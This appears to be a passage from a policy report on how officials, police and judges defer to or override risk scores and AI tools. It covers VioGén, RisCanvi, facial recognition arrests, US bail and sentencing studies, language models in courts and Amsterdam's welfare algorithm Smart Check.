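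The government has separately announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities. It expects to publish the findings and present them to Parliament in the first half of 2027, after the escalation pathway begins.

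## Risk scores and face matching in policing and prisons

Spanish police use a risk score to decide how to protect women who report violence by a partner. Unlike Australia's aged care assessors, they can change the score, but they reportedly leave about 95% of scores unchanged. Spain is one of the few countries with a figure for how often officials follow a tool in real cases.

### How VioGén works

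The interior ministry introduced the system, VioGén, in 2007. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the protocol from the ministry's security department (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). An officer fills in a form, answering yes, no or "not known" for each risk indicator. The officer should check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and relatives, and must finish a first assessment before she leaves the station. The police can then revise it for up to 72 hours.

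The New York Times investigation *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the form then had 35 questions, including whether the man had used a weapon and whether his threats had escalated in the last six months. Some answers, such as those about jealousy or suicidal tendencies, count for more than others. The ministry has not released the formula.

The software then assigns one of four levels, each with compulsory protection measures that also apply at every higher level. The case numbers below are for the end of October 2026 and come from Elia (2026), *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*.

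| Level | Active cases | Examples of protection | Reassessment |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 16,405 | Occasional patrols near her home, work and children's school | Within 30 days |
| High | 1,026 | Frequent checks on the man's movements, request for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
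| Extreme | 20 | Permanent protection by officers | Within 72 hours |

According to the protocol, the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the software. But officers can only raise the risk level, for example after noticing a danger that the form doesn't cover, and have to accept a level they think is too high.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, and officials gave The New York Times the same number ten years later. The ministry has revised the protocol several times since 2014, so the figure may no longer describe how officers work.

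It also appears in an outside audit by Eticas, a Spanish foundation that examines algorithms. According to Eticas (2024), the ministry never took up the foundation's offer of a free, confidential internal audit. In 2021 Eticas began work without access to the system, together with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women interviewed had experienced problems with VioGén and that only 35% knew their score. Women in contact with a support group may have had worse experiences than others, so the 80% figure might not apply to everyone the police assess.

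### Women killed after a low score

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack and that he regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her at low risk, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later he killed her. The New York Times found that nobody had interviewed her neighbours, who had heard her screams, or staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. The police noted in a report that she was tired and wanted to go home. When her brother-in-law later asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer told him the police wouldn't act because of the low score.

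An officer might have saved her by overriding the score, or by gathering better information before calculating it. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly got a low score because she knew some of the officers and was afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her risk level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

The case of Stefany González Escarraman is stronger evidence of undue deference. In 2016 she told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her and that something he threw had hit their three-year-old child. The interview took about five hours. VioGén rated her risk as negligible, then the level below low, and a judge cited the score when refusing a restraining order. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately.

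The New York Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after an assessment. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. That sounds as if the score is worse than useless, but about 83% of active cases had a low or negligible rating in 2024. If the share was similar when the women died, those with a medium or higher rating were nearly four times as likely to be killed:

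$$\frac{43/17}{55/83} \approx 3.8$$

This estimate is rough because the deaths come from reports published between 2010 and 2022, while the case figures are from a single year. It may understate how well the score separates the groups, since women at higher levels get more protection. The ministry adds that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

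Homicide is also very rare among the women assessed. The ministry puts it at about 0.03%, or 30 in every 100,000. Suppose a much better tool identified 27 of those 30 and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others. It would miss three women who would be killed and flag about 5,000 who would not, or about 185 for each woman it correctly identified. Giving every woman flagged permanent protection would take a large share of the police force.

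For this reason, Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, urges caution about blaming VioGén for homicides. Her team of legal scholars and statisticians at two universities in Valencia, working mainly with data from before 2023, found the tool good at identifying low risk, since most women rated at that level suffered no later attack. It was less good at identifying high risk, although police protection probably prevented some of the attacks it had predicted. The team's incomplete data also suggested that women born outside Spain got less protection, or less effective protection. Hemid, who was born in Morocco, may have been one of them.

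The government credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of gender violence cases to about 15%. Martínez Garay's team found the ministry's claims of success consistent with the data, but noted that it is hard to know what would have happened without the tool. Training, new laws and extra police attention could also have contributed to the drop.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The police began using new software, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and a new protocol followed on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The protocol abolished the "negligible" risk level, partly because some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks. It also requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which addresses one of the problems Eticas found.

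Abolishing the level seems to have moved few women into a higher category. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that about 85% of active cases were classed as facing little risk in November 2024. In October 2026, almost 84% were at low risk. A separate warning marks cases that could turn lethal, and the ministry counted 14,037 cases with this warning in October, over 13 times as many as it rated high or extreme. If a woman at medium risk has this warning, police must ask prosecutors to seek an electronic tag for the man.

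Partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain in 2026 by 23 November, Elia reports. Thirteen had made a previous complaint, and eight had a restraining order in force. In October the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén because four of the eight women killed in the region had been rated at low risk (Herrera Nieto, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén tras cuatro crímenes machistas*). Since most women in the system are rated at low risk, four deaths can't show whether the scores have become less accurate.

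In July the equality ministry proposed that police should not reduce a woman's protection because she withdraws her complaint, according to *Igualdad plantea no rebajar la protección de las víctimas* (Martínez Collado, 2026). This would help women who withdraw out of fear. In November Spain's transparency council gave the interior ministry ten days to disclose the system's technical failures, according to *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026). The ministry is also preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of murders and attempted murders. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the next government will have to introduce it.

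### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia runs its own prisons, and since 2009 staff there have used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate several risks, including violence in prison, failure to return from leave and violent reoffending. The results inform decisions about a prisoner's regime, leave and parole. Staff reportedly disagree with the tool in only about 3% of cases, which would be even less often than the police depart from VioGén.

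Martínez Garay and her colleagues examined RisCanvi's estimates of violent reoffending. They found that, like VioGén, it was fairly good at identifying people at low risk, but many prisoners it rated as high risk did not reoffend. Overestimating risk does more harm in a prison, where it may keep a man locked up, than in VioGén's case, where officers spend time protecting a woman unnecessarily.

An official who accepts every low score and questions every high one could have the same acceptance rate as one who does the opposite, but the prisoners would fare very differently. The tool's managers seem to understand this. According to the study, they think low scores should lead to more freedom, but high scores should not automatically lead to harsher treatment. Prosecutors, however, tend to give great weight to a medium or high score when a court reviews a prisoner's classification.

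The tool also uses some information that is hard to justify as grounds for restricting liberty, such as relatives' criminal records. The researchers found unusually severe results for prisoners with mental health problems, addictions or very poor backgrounds, but not for foreigners. They could investigate this because the Catalan government publishes anonymised data, and they recommend that the interior ministry do the same for VioGén.

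### What an acceptance rate can show

A low override rate doesn't by itself show that officers defer too much to VioGén. Most women are at the same risk level, so high agreement is likely however officers make their decisions. Two officers assigning levels at random in the proportions of October 2026 would agree with each other in about 72% of cases. An officer who rated every woman low would agree with the software in 84%.

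The ban on lowering the level also raises the acceptance rate. Suppose an officer disagrees with 100 of 1,000 scores, and thinks half of those are too low and half too high. She can raise the 50 low ones but can't lower the others, so her acceptance rate will be 95% although she disagrees with 10% of the scores. She can also influence the score through her answers on the form. If she is unsure whether the man's threats have escalated but fears for the woman, she can answer "yes" instead of "not known", and the records will show that she accepted the resulting score.

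If the 5% rate held for all 7.1 million assessments, officers raised the level about 355,000 times, so some of them were clearly willing to disagree with it.

A better test would record the officer's judgement before showing the score. Ujué Agudo, a researcher who studies how AI influences people's decisions, recommended this order to The New York Times. If officers beforehand chose "medium" in 20% of the cases that the software rated low, but raised the rating in only 5% of them after seeing the score, they would be changing their minds because of it. Researchers would then have to follow what happened to the women to find out whether the changes improved the officers' decisions.

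### Chicago's list

In 2013, Chicago's police began a pilot of the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom a model had identified as most likely to be involved in a shooting. The model based its predictions partly on who had been arrested together. The department passed the names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene before anyone got hurt.

*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND evaluation of the pilot, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and checked whether the city's homicide trend had changed. The list had no detectable effect on homicides. People on it were as likely as the comparison group to become victims of a shooting, but more likely to be arrested for one.

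The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, officers acted on the predictions, but not for the programme's intended purpose. The researchers also found no clear guidance on what officers should do with a prediction. Matching can't rule out other explanations, since people on the list may have differed from the comparison group in ways the records didn't show.

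Later versions of the list scored almost 400,000 people. The department stopped using it in November 2019. Two months later, a report by the city's inspector general criticised unreliable scores, poor training and weak controls on who could see the scores. The model also counted arrests that had not led to convictions, although an arrest is a flawed measure of crime.

### Arrests after a face match

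Facial recognition software compares an image of a face, such as one from a shop's security camera, with a database of police or driving licence photographs, and lists the closest matches. American police departments that use it commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead they must confirm with other evidence.

The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police had wrongfully arrested at least eight Americans after a facial recognition match. Officers could have cleared most of them with basic checks, such as asking for an alibi, comparing tattoos, or following up fingerprints and DNA. Of the 23 departments with detailed records that the newspaper examined, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. Few departments keep full records of their searches, so the true number of wrongful arrests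 could be much higher, and nobody can say what share of matches lead to a wrongful arrest.

Robert Williams was among the first people known to have been wrongly arrested after a face match. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 for stealing watches, after software matched an old licence photograph of him to a blurred image of the thief. The match report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not probable cause for arrest. A detective then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft, and she picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours.

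The detective's further evidence wasn't independent of the software's match. The software had chosen Williams out of a huge number of people because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the same video with six photographs would be likely to pick him too, whether or not he was guilty. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up.

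Other departments have continued to make the same mistake. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face match and an identification from photographs, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. The New York Times reported that his phone records placed him miles away at the time. This case fits the definition of automation bias better than most VioGén cases do, because the officers had contrary evidence in the file. However, the witness's confidence may have persuaded them more than the software did.

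### Officers who resist

Some police officers resist predictive tools. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed a large urban police department and a criminal court in the United States at length. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), they report that managers were keen on the tools and staff were reluctant, as Christin had found in courts and newsrooms. Many officers feared that the tools would devalue their experience and let managers monitor them. Some were slow to use a tool when told to, and others withheld or obscured the data it needed.

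Brayne and Christin concluded that the tools had moved discretion to places where it was harder to see. A Dutch study of predictive policing by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) found something similar. Intelligence officers had to explain an algorithm's burglary predictions to the police on patrol, but they couldn't tell how it had reached them, so they increasingly substituted their own judgement. As a result, the advice that patrol officers followed often came from the intelligence officers, even though it appeared to come from the algorithm.

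Fieldwork of this kind can reveal workarounds that an acceptance rate would hide, but it doesn't show how common they are across a country or whether officers were right to use them. A patrol officer who ignores a prediction may know something about the neighbourhood that the model doesn't include, or may just dislike being told where to patrol.

### Why some officers follow and others resist

Time pressure helps explain the difference. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases of gender violence arrived there every day, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Accepting the risk level VioGén assigns takes no further work, while raising it commits colleagues to extra patrols. Specialist units could share the assessments, but *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that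 many are overloaded or don't exist yet. By contrast, a patrol officer usually saves time by ignoring a prediction about where burglaries will happen.

The risk of blame differs too. Nobody can easily trace a burglary to the officer who skipped a recommended street, but if a woman dies after reporting her husband, her file will contain a risk score. An officer who accepted that score can at least say that the system produced it. But this defence has limits. Agudo complains that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame the human supervisor when it fails.

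Who sees the score also matters. A VioGén report goes into the police file that judges and prosecutors receive, so an error at the station can influence people who never met the woman. Chicago's list gave names to officers who wanted suspects, and a face match gives one to a detective with an unsolved case. Officers seem most willing to follow a tool that makes their own work easier, and most resistant to one that lets managers direct or watch them. This explanation fits the cases here, but only an experiment that varied these conditions separately could confirm it.

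### New prediction projects

In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a British Ministry of Justice project, originally called the "homicide prediction project", which studied whether police data could improve the ministry's estimates of who might kill. The ministry said that the work was for research only and used data about convicted offenders. Statewatch argued from the documents that the project also used data about victims and other people without convictions. In August, the British government announced plans for an AI map, due by 2030, that would predict where crime was likely. The map would identify places rather than individuals, but it could still lead police to send more officers to areas that they already police heavily.

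Voters may not consider whether the police can use such tools properly. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,200 American adults about AI in policing for *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*. People were more supportive of its use by a local sheriff than by the FBI, but information about whether the agency had the necessary resources and expertise made no difference.

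Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Martínez Garay and her colleagues think that neither VioGén nor RisCanvi counts as AI under the Act, because neither adapts once in use. In their view, the Act covered only VeriPol, software that Spain's national police used to spot false robbery reports and stopped using in 2024, according to the news organisation Civio. This is open to challenge, since the Act's definition says only that a system "may" adapt. If they are right, a simple formula that helps decide which women get police protection is exempt from rules that would apply to a more sophisticated program doing the same job.

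## Risk scores and language models in courts

American judges overrule risk scores far more often than Spanish police officers overrule VioGén. In one large city, judges departed from more than half of a risk tool's recommendations to detain someone. This suggests that judges still use their own judgement, but they can overrule good advice as well as bad, so researchers have also tried to find out whether the departures improve decisions.

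Most of this research concerns bail, where a judge may demand a payment before letting a defendant wait for trial at home. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. White couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). When a judge frees someone who then commits a crime, people can see the mistake, but they can't tell when she has jailed someone who would have come back to court.

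### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. From March 2011 its tool was a list of twelve questions, each worth a few points. A total of 5 or less meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 or more high risk. A court officer described the case to the judge by phone and could mention the risk level. The judge decided within minutes.

In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

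Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examined more than a million Kentucky cases. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law changed, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept (2020). The law had only a small effect on how many people got out of jail before trial, presumably because many of those excused from posting bail could have afforded it. Missed court dates and crimes before trial both increased. After accounting for differing regional trends, Stevenson found no change in racial disparities in detention.

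Judges may have gradually returned to their earlier practice out of habit, or because they noticed that more of the people they released were missing court. The decline fits either explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the fear that judges who have a tool will rely on it more each year.

### Who takes the blame

Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires someone to set a threshold. In Kentucky, the legislature set the cut-off at 14, and about 90% of cases fell below it, although judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. A cut-off of about 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice.

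In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the 2011 law to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Judges could already learn the risk level before June 2011, and the formula stayed the same afterwards. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys information, adding one should not have changed judges' decisions.

She first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which didn't. Decisions to release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the first group, from 31%, with no similar rise in the second.

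Her other comparison was of people close to the cut-off. Suppose a man has another case pending (7 points), once failed to appear in court (2), has misdemeanour convictions (2) and has a history of drug abuse (2). His total is 13, so the law recommends release without money bail. If he also had a felony conviction, he would score 14 and the law would make no recommendation.

After the law, people just below the line between "moderate" and "high" risk were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just above it. Part of that gap arose because "moderate" is a more favorable label and people just above the line were more likely to have felony convictions. Those differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of people just above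 the line who avoided money bail.

The law also required judges to hear a risk level that some had previously done without, which complicated the analysis. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

Her explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less costly to the judge. Let $p$ be the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or offend, and $B$ the damage to the judge's reputation if he does. Let $q$ be the chance that money bail would keep him in jail, and $J$ the cost to the judge of jailing him. She demands money when

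$$pB > qJ$$

Suppose $p = 0.2$, $B = 10$, $q = 0.5$ and $J = 2$. The judge's expected loss is 2 if she releases the defendant and 1 if she demands money, so she demands money. If she can say that she followed the legislature's recommendation, $B$ might fall to 4. Her expected loss from releasing him would then be 0.8, so she would release him, although his risk has not changed.

The results are good evidence that recommendations influence judges beyond the information they provide, but weaker evidence that judges follow them to avoid blame. Judges may have thought that elected legislators were entitled to set the policy, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright says only that her findings are consistent with the blame theory.

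Fear of blame can also push judges to follow harsh recommendations. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after someone given low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail didn't match the risk assessment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra deference seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

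### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly so that judges would send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. Stevenson and another economist, Jennifer Doleac, reported in the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* that many judges in Kentucky and Virginia ignored risk-score recommendations. Their later work on Virginia found that the score's influence declined over time, according to a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*. In a simulation where judges always followed the advice to keep someone out of prison, fewer people were in prison and sentences were shorter, but reoffending rose slightly.

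A bail judge is supposed to consider little except risk, but a sentencing judge may also consider how much punishment someone deserves. This makes it harder to evaluate judges' decisions to override risk scores. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so their age raises their scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who is lenient with a nineteen-year-old despite a high score may still fully agree with the prediction.

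Other departures are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more lenient than the tool recommended towards some defendants, depending on age, marriage and employment, but gave black defendants longer sentences. Discretion weakened the reform in both cases, although the leniency was merciful and the longer sentences may have reflected prejudice.

### When judges overrule the tool

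The 2023 working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention only for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of the total. Judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

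Judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them. The tool still influenced their decisions, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

A judge might override the tool only because she accepts more risk than its designers did, which isn't a prediction error. To control for such differences, the economists compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80 out of 100 people, they asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

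The selective labels problem arises here too, since this judge had jailed some of those 80. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, the economists dealt with it by comparing judges who received similar cases. They plotted misconduct against release rates across judges, then extended the line to the point where everyone below a given score is released.

At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to 24 more people missing court or being rearrested for every 1,000 released than the tool's would have. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the economists counted only missed court dates or only violent crime, so a special concern with violence doesn't explain them.

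The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who were similar on the tool's own measures, so the difference probably lay in how they used the rest of the report. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings that the defendant might harm someone. These weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

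After hearing that a defendant awaiting trial had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them next, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). In a survey, these judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The better judges also ordered treatment or counselling more often.

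A court would struggle to let only the good judges override the tool, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Experience and party affiliation don't help, because the good judges and the others were alike in both. The court could more easily train all its judges to look for the information that the better ones use.

The study can show that following the tool more strictly would have reduced misconduct, but not whether judges decide better with it than without it, because every judge in the city had the tool.

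### Two randomised trials

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly varied whether a judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Many American courts use the PSA, which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge disagreed with the PSA in 30% of the cases where its advice was withheld and in about 25% of those where it was shown. Seeing the advice did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

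Nobody can observe all of a judge's errors, but if defendants are randomly assigned to two groups, the difference between the judge's errors in each can be measured. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number, $U$, would offend if released without bail. The judge sets bail for 250 in each group.

- Without the tool, 150 of the people released offend. The other $U - 150$ offenders are among the 250, so $400 - U$ people got bail needlessly.
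- With the tool, 140 of the people released offend, and by the same reasoning $390 - U$ got bail needlessly.

The tool has prevented ten errors of each kind, whatever $U$ is. In the real trial, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

The PSA would have done worse alone. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the unaided judge set it in 25%. Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers could calculate only a range for the tool's errors, but it would clearly have imposed more needless bail, especially on non-white defendants, without significantly reducing the number of missed offenders.

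In Utah, the same tool was more lenient than the judges, and seeing its advice made them more lenient too. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases there. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges still required cash bail about 80% of the time if they hadn't seen its advice and about 72% if they had. The tool's value therefore depends heavily on how harmful bail is. The more harmful the researchers assumed bail to be, the more often decisions made with the tool were better than those made without it.

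The PSA scores people the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. Those rules and the habits of local judges can make the same tool harsh in Wisconsin and lenient in Utah.

Imai and colleagues also apply to the PSA an objection that Wang and colleagues raised against predictive tools in general. The PSA predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, not what difference bail would make.

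### How the studies fit together

Angelova and colleagues found that the tool chose better than most judges, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it would have decided worse. Both findings can be true even of a single tool. Suppose that 20 out of 100 defendants would offend if released, and that bail counts as detention.

| | People held | Offenders missed | People held needlessly | Total errors |
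|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Tool, holding as many people as the judge | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Tool, using its own threshold | 40 | 6 | 26 | 32 |

The tool ranks people by risk better than the judge does, so it does better when both detain 20 people. It does worse than the judge when it uses its own threshold, because it then detains many more people. The override study compared them at equal numbers of detentions, and the Wisconsin trial came closer to comparing them at the tool's own threshold.

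The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an offender is four times as bad as holding someone needlessly, the judge's weighted errors in this example total 60 and the tool's, at its own threshold, total 50, so the tool again does better. When the researchers looked at missed court dates in Wisconsin, the judge was clearly better if setting bail needlessly was at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to set it for someone who then didn't appear. At lower ratios the result was uncertain, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio they tried.

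The city and Dane County also had different tools. The city developed its own and updated it using data on local defendants, which may have helped the tool rank them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and find no sign that judges rely on them too much. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The tools are moderately accurate. Six bail tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most are simple points systems, so the results may not apply to more advanced tools.

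On average, judges defer little to algorithms, but there are exceptions. In Kentucky a recommendation changed many marginal decisions, at least for two years, and elections made judges follow harsh advice. A low rate of deference also doesn't mean that judges decide independently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended.

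### What *State v. Loomis* allows

A defendant can't tell from averages whether a score lengthened his own sentence. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man, raised this problem after he pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him as high risk, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison.

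Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score described a group instead of him, and that it unlawfully took account of his sex. In 2016 the state's supreme court rejected all three arguments. It said that he could check the facts that went into the score and that the judge remained free to disagree with the result. The court accepted the use of sex because including it made predictions more accurate. This reasoning has some support, since tools that ignore sex tend to overstate women's risk of reoffending.

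The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when deciding whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison, whether an offender could be supervised safely, and what conditions to set. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score can't be the determining factor in whether supervision is safe enough. Reports containing a score must include warnings that the formula is secret, that the tool compares offenders with a national sample, and that studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minorities. The warnings must also state that such tools need regular re-testing and that the developers didn't design COMPAS for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

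These limits are difficult to enforce. A judge who considers a man's "high risk" score when setting the conditions of his supervision can't easily put it out of her mind when deciding the length of his sentence. The warnings may make her more sceptical, but they include no guidance on how far to discount a minority defendant's score. She could ignore a useful score, or make only a token adjustment to an unreliable one, and still comply with the ruling.

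### Language models compared with judges

Unlike a risk score, which gives a judge one number, a language model can weigh the arguments and write the judgment. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o would decide an appeal, using an earlier experiment in which 31 American federal judges had considered a fictional war crimes case. The earlier experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the conviction.

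The human judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent, and GPT-4o did the reverse. Posner and Saran couldn't get it to behave like the judges by changing its instructions. They concluded that it was a formalist, meaning it applied the legal rules and disregarded everything else.

Supporters of algorithms could reasonably say that the machine did the job better, since a pleasant personality has no bearing on guilt. But ignoring such traits would be a fault where judges are legally expected to consider someone's circumstances, as they often are in sentencing. Only about eight judges decided each of the four versions of the case, so the results for human judges are fragile.

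For their Wisconsin cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, a free language model from Meta, the same facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It set needless bail much more often than the judge did and made more errors overall. Llama 3 had only this short list of facts, though, and both it and GPT-4o are far behind the models of late 2026.

### Language models in real courts

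Courts have mostly allowed judges to use language models for support but not to delegate decisions to them. Interim guidance for American federal courts in July 2025 permitted experiments but warned against handing over core judicial functions. Guidance for judges in England and Wales accepts AI for summarising text but advises against using it for legal research. In September 2025 a British tax judge disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents and said he had checked the summaries and made the decision himself. In a case about a dog left in a hot car, an appeal judge in Washington, DC, asked ChatGPT whether the danger was common knowledge and cited the answer in his dissent.

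The known failures involve invented or garbled law that nobody checked. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders. They later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other, and that both drafts were issued without the usual review. In Georgia, a trial judge signed a divorce order that cited nonexistent cases, apparently copied from a draft by the husband's lawyer. The appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer.

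Nobody knows how common such mistakes are, since a court usually learns of one only when the losing side looks up the citations. Relying on these filings and drafts also differs from the deference that researchers measure with risk scores, because a judge who sees a score knows that a tool produced it. Wingate and Neals were relying on their staff, as judges have always done, and the Georgia judge was relying on a lawyer.

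A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh, India, relied on rulings that an AI tool had made up. The state's high court still let the decision stand because it considered the legal reasoning sound. In early 2026 India's Supreme Court took up the case and said that basing a decision on invented rulings would be misconduct, not merely an error.

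## What happens to citizen participation

People on benefits usually can't examine a tool before it scores them unless the government consults them first. Critics argue that officials who rely on algorithms come to see consultation as slow or biased, and abandon it. Australia fits this account, because the government removed the aged care override apparently without telling the senators who scrutinised the rules. Amsterdam is a harder case for it, because the city consulted widely about its welfare algorithm, Smart Check, including with people on welfare.

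### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. In one document, the city projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 fewer people would face debt collection.

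The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation. The developers left out gender and nationality, and chose a type of model that people can inspect. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with the city's help, noticed that more than half of these training cases had deserved investigation, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such a sample is likely to overestimate risk.

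The city also had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

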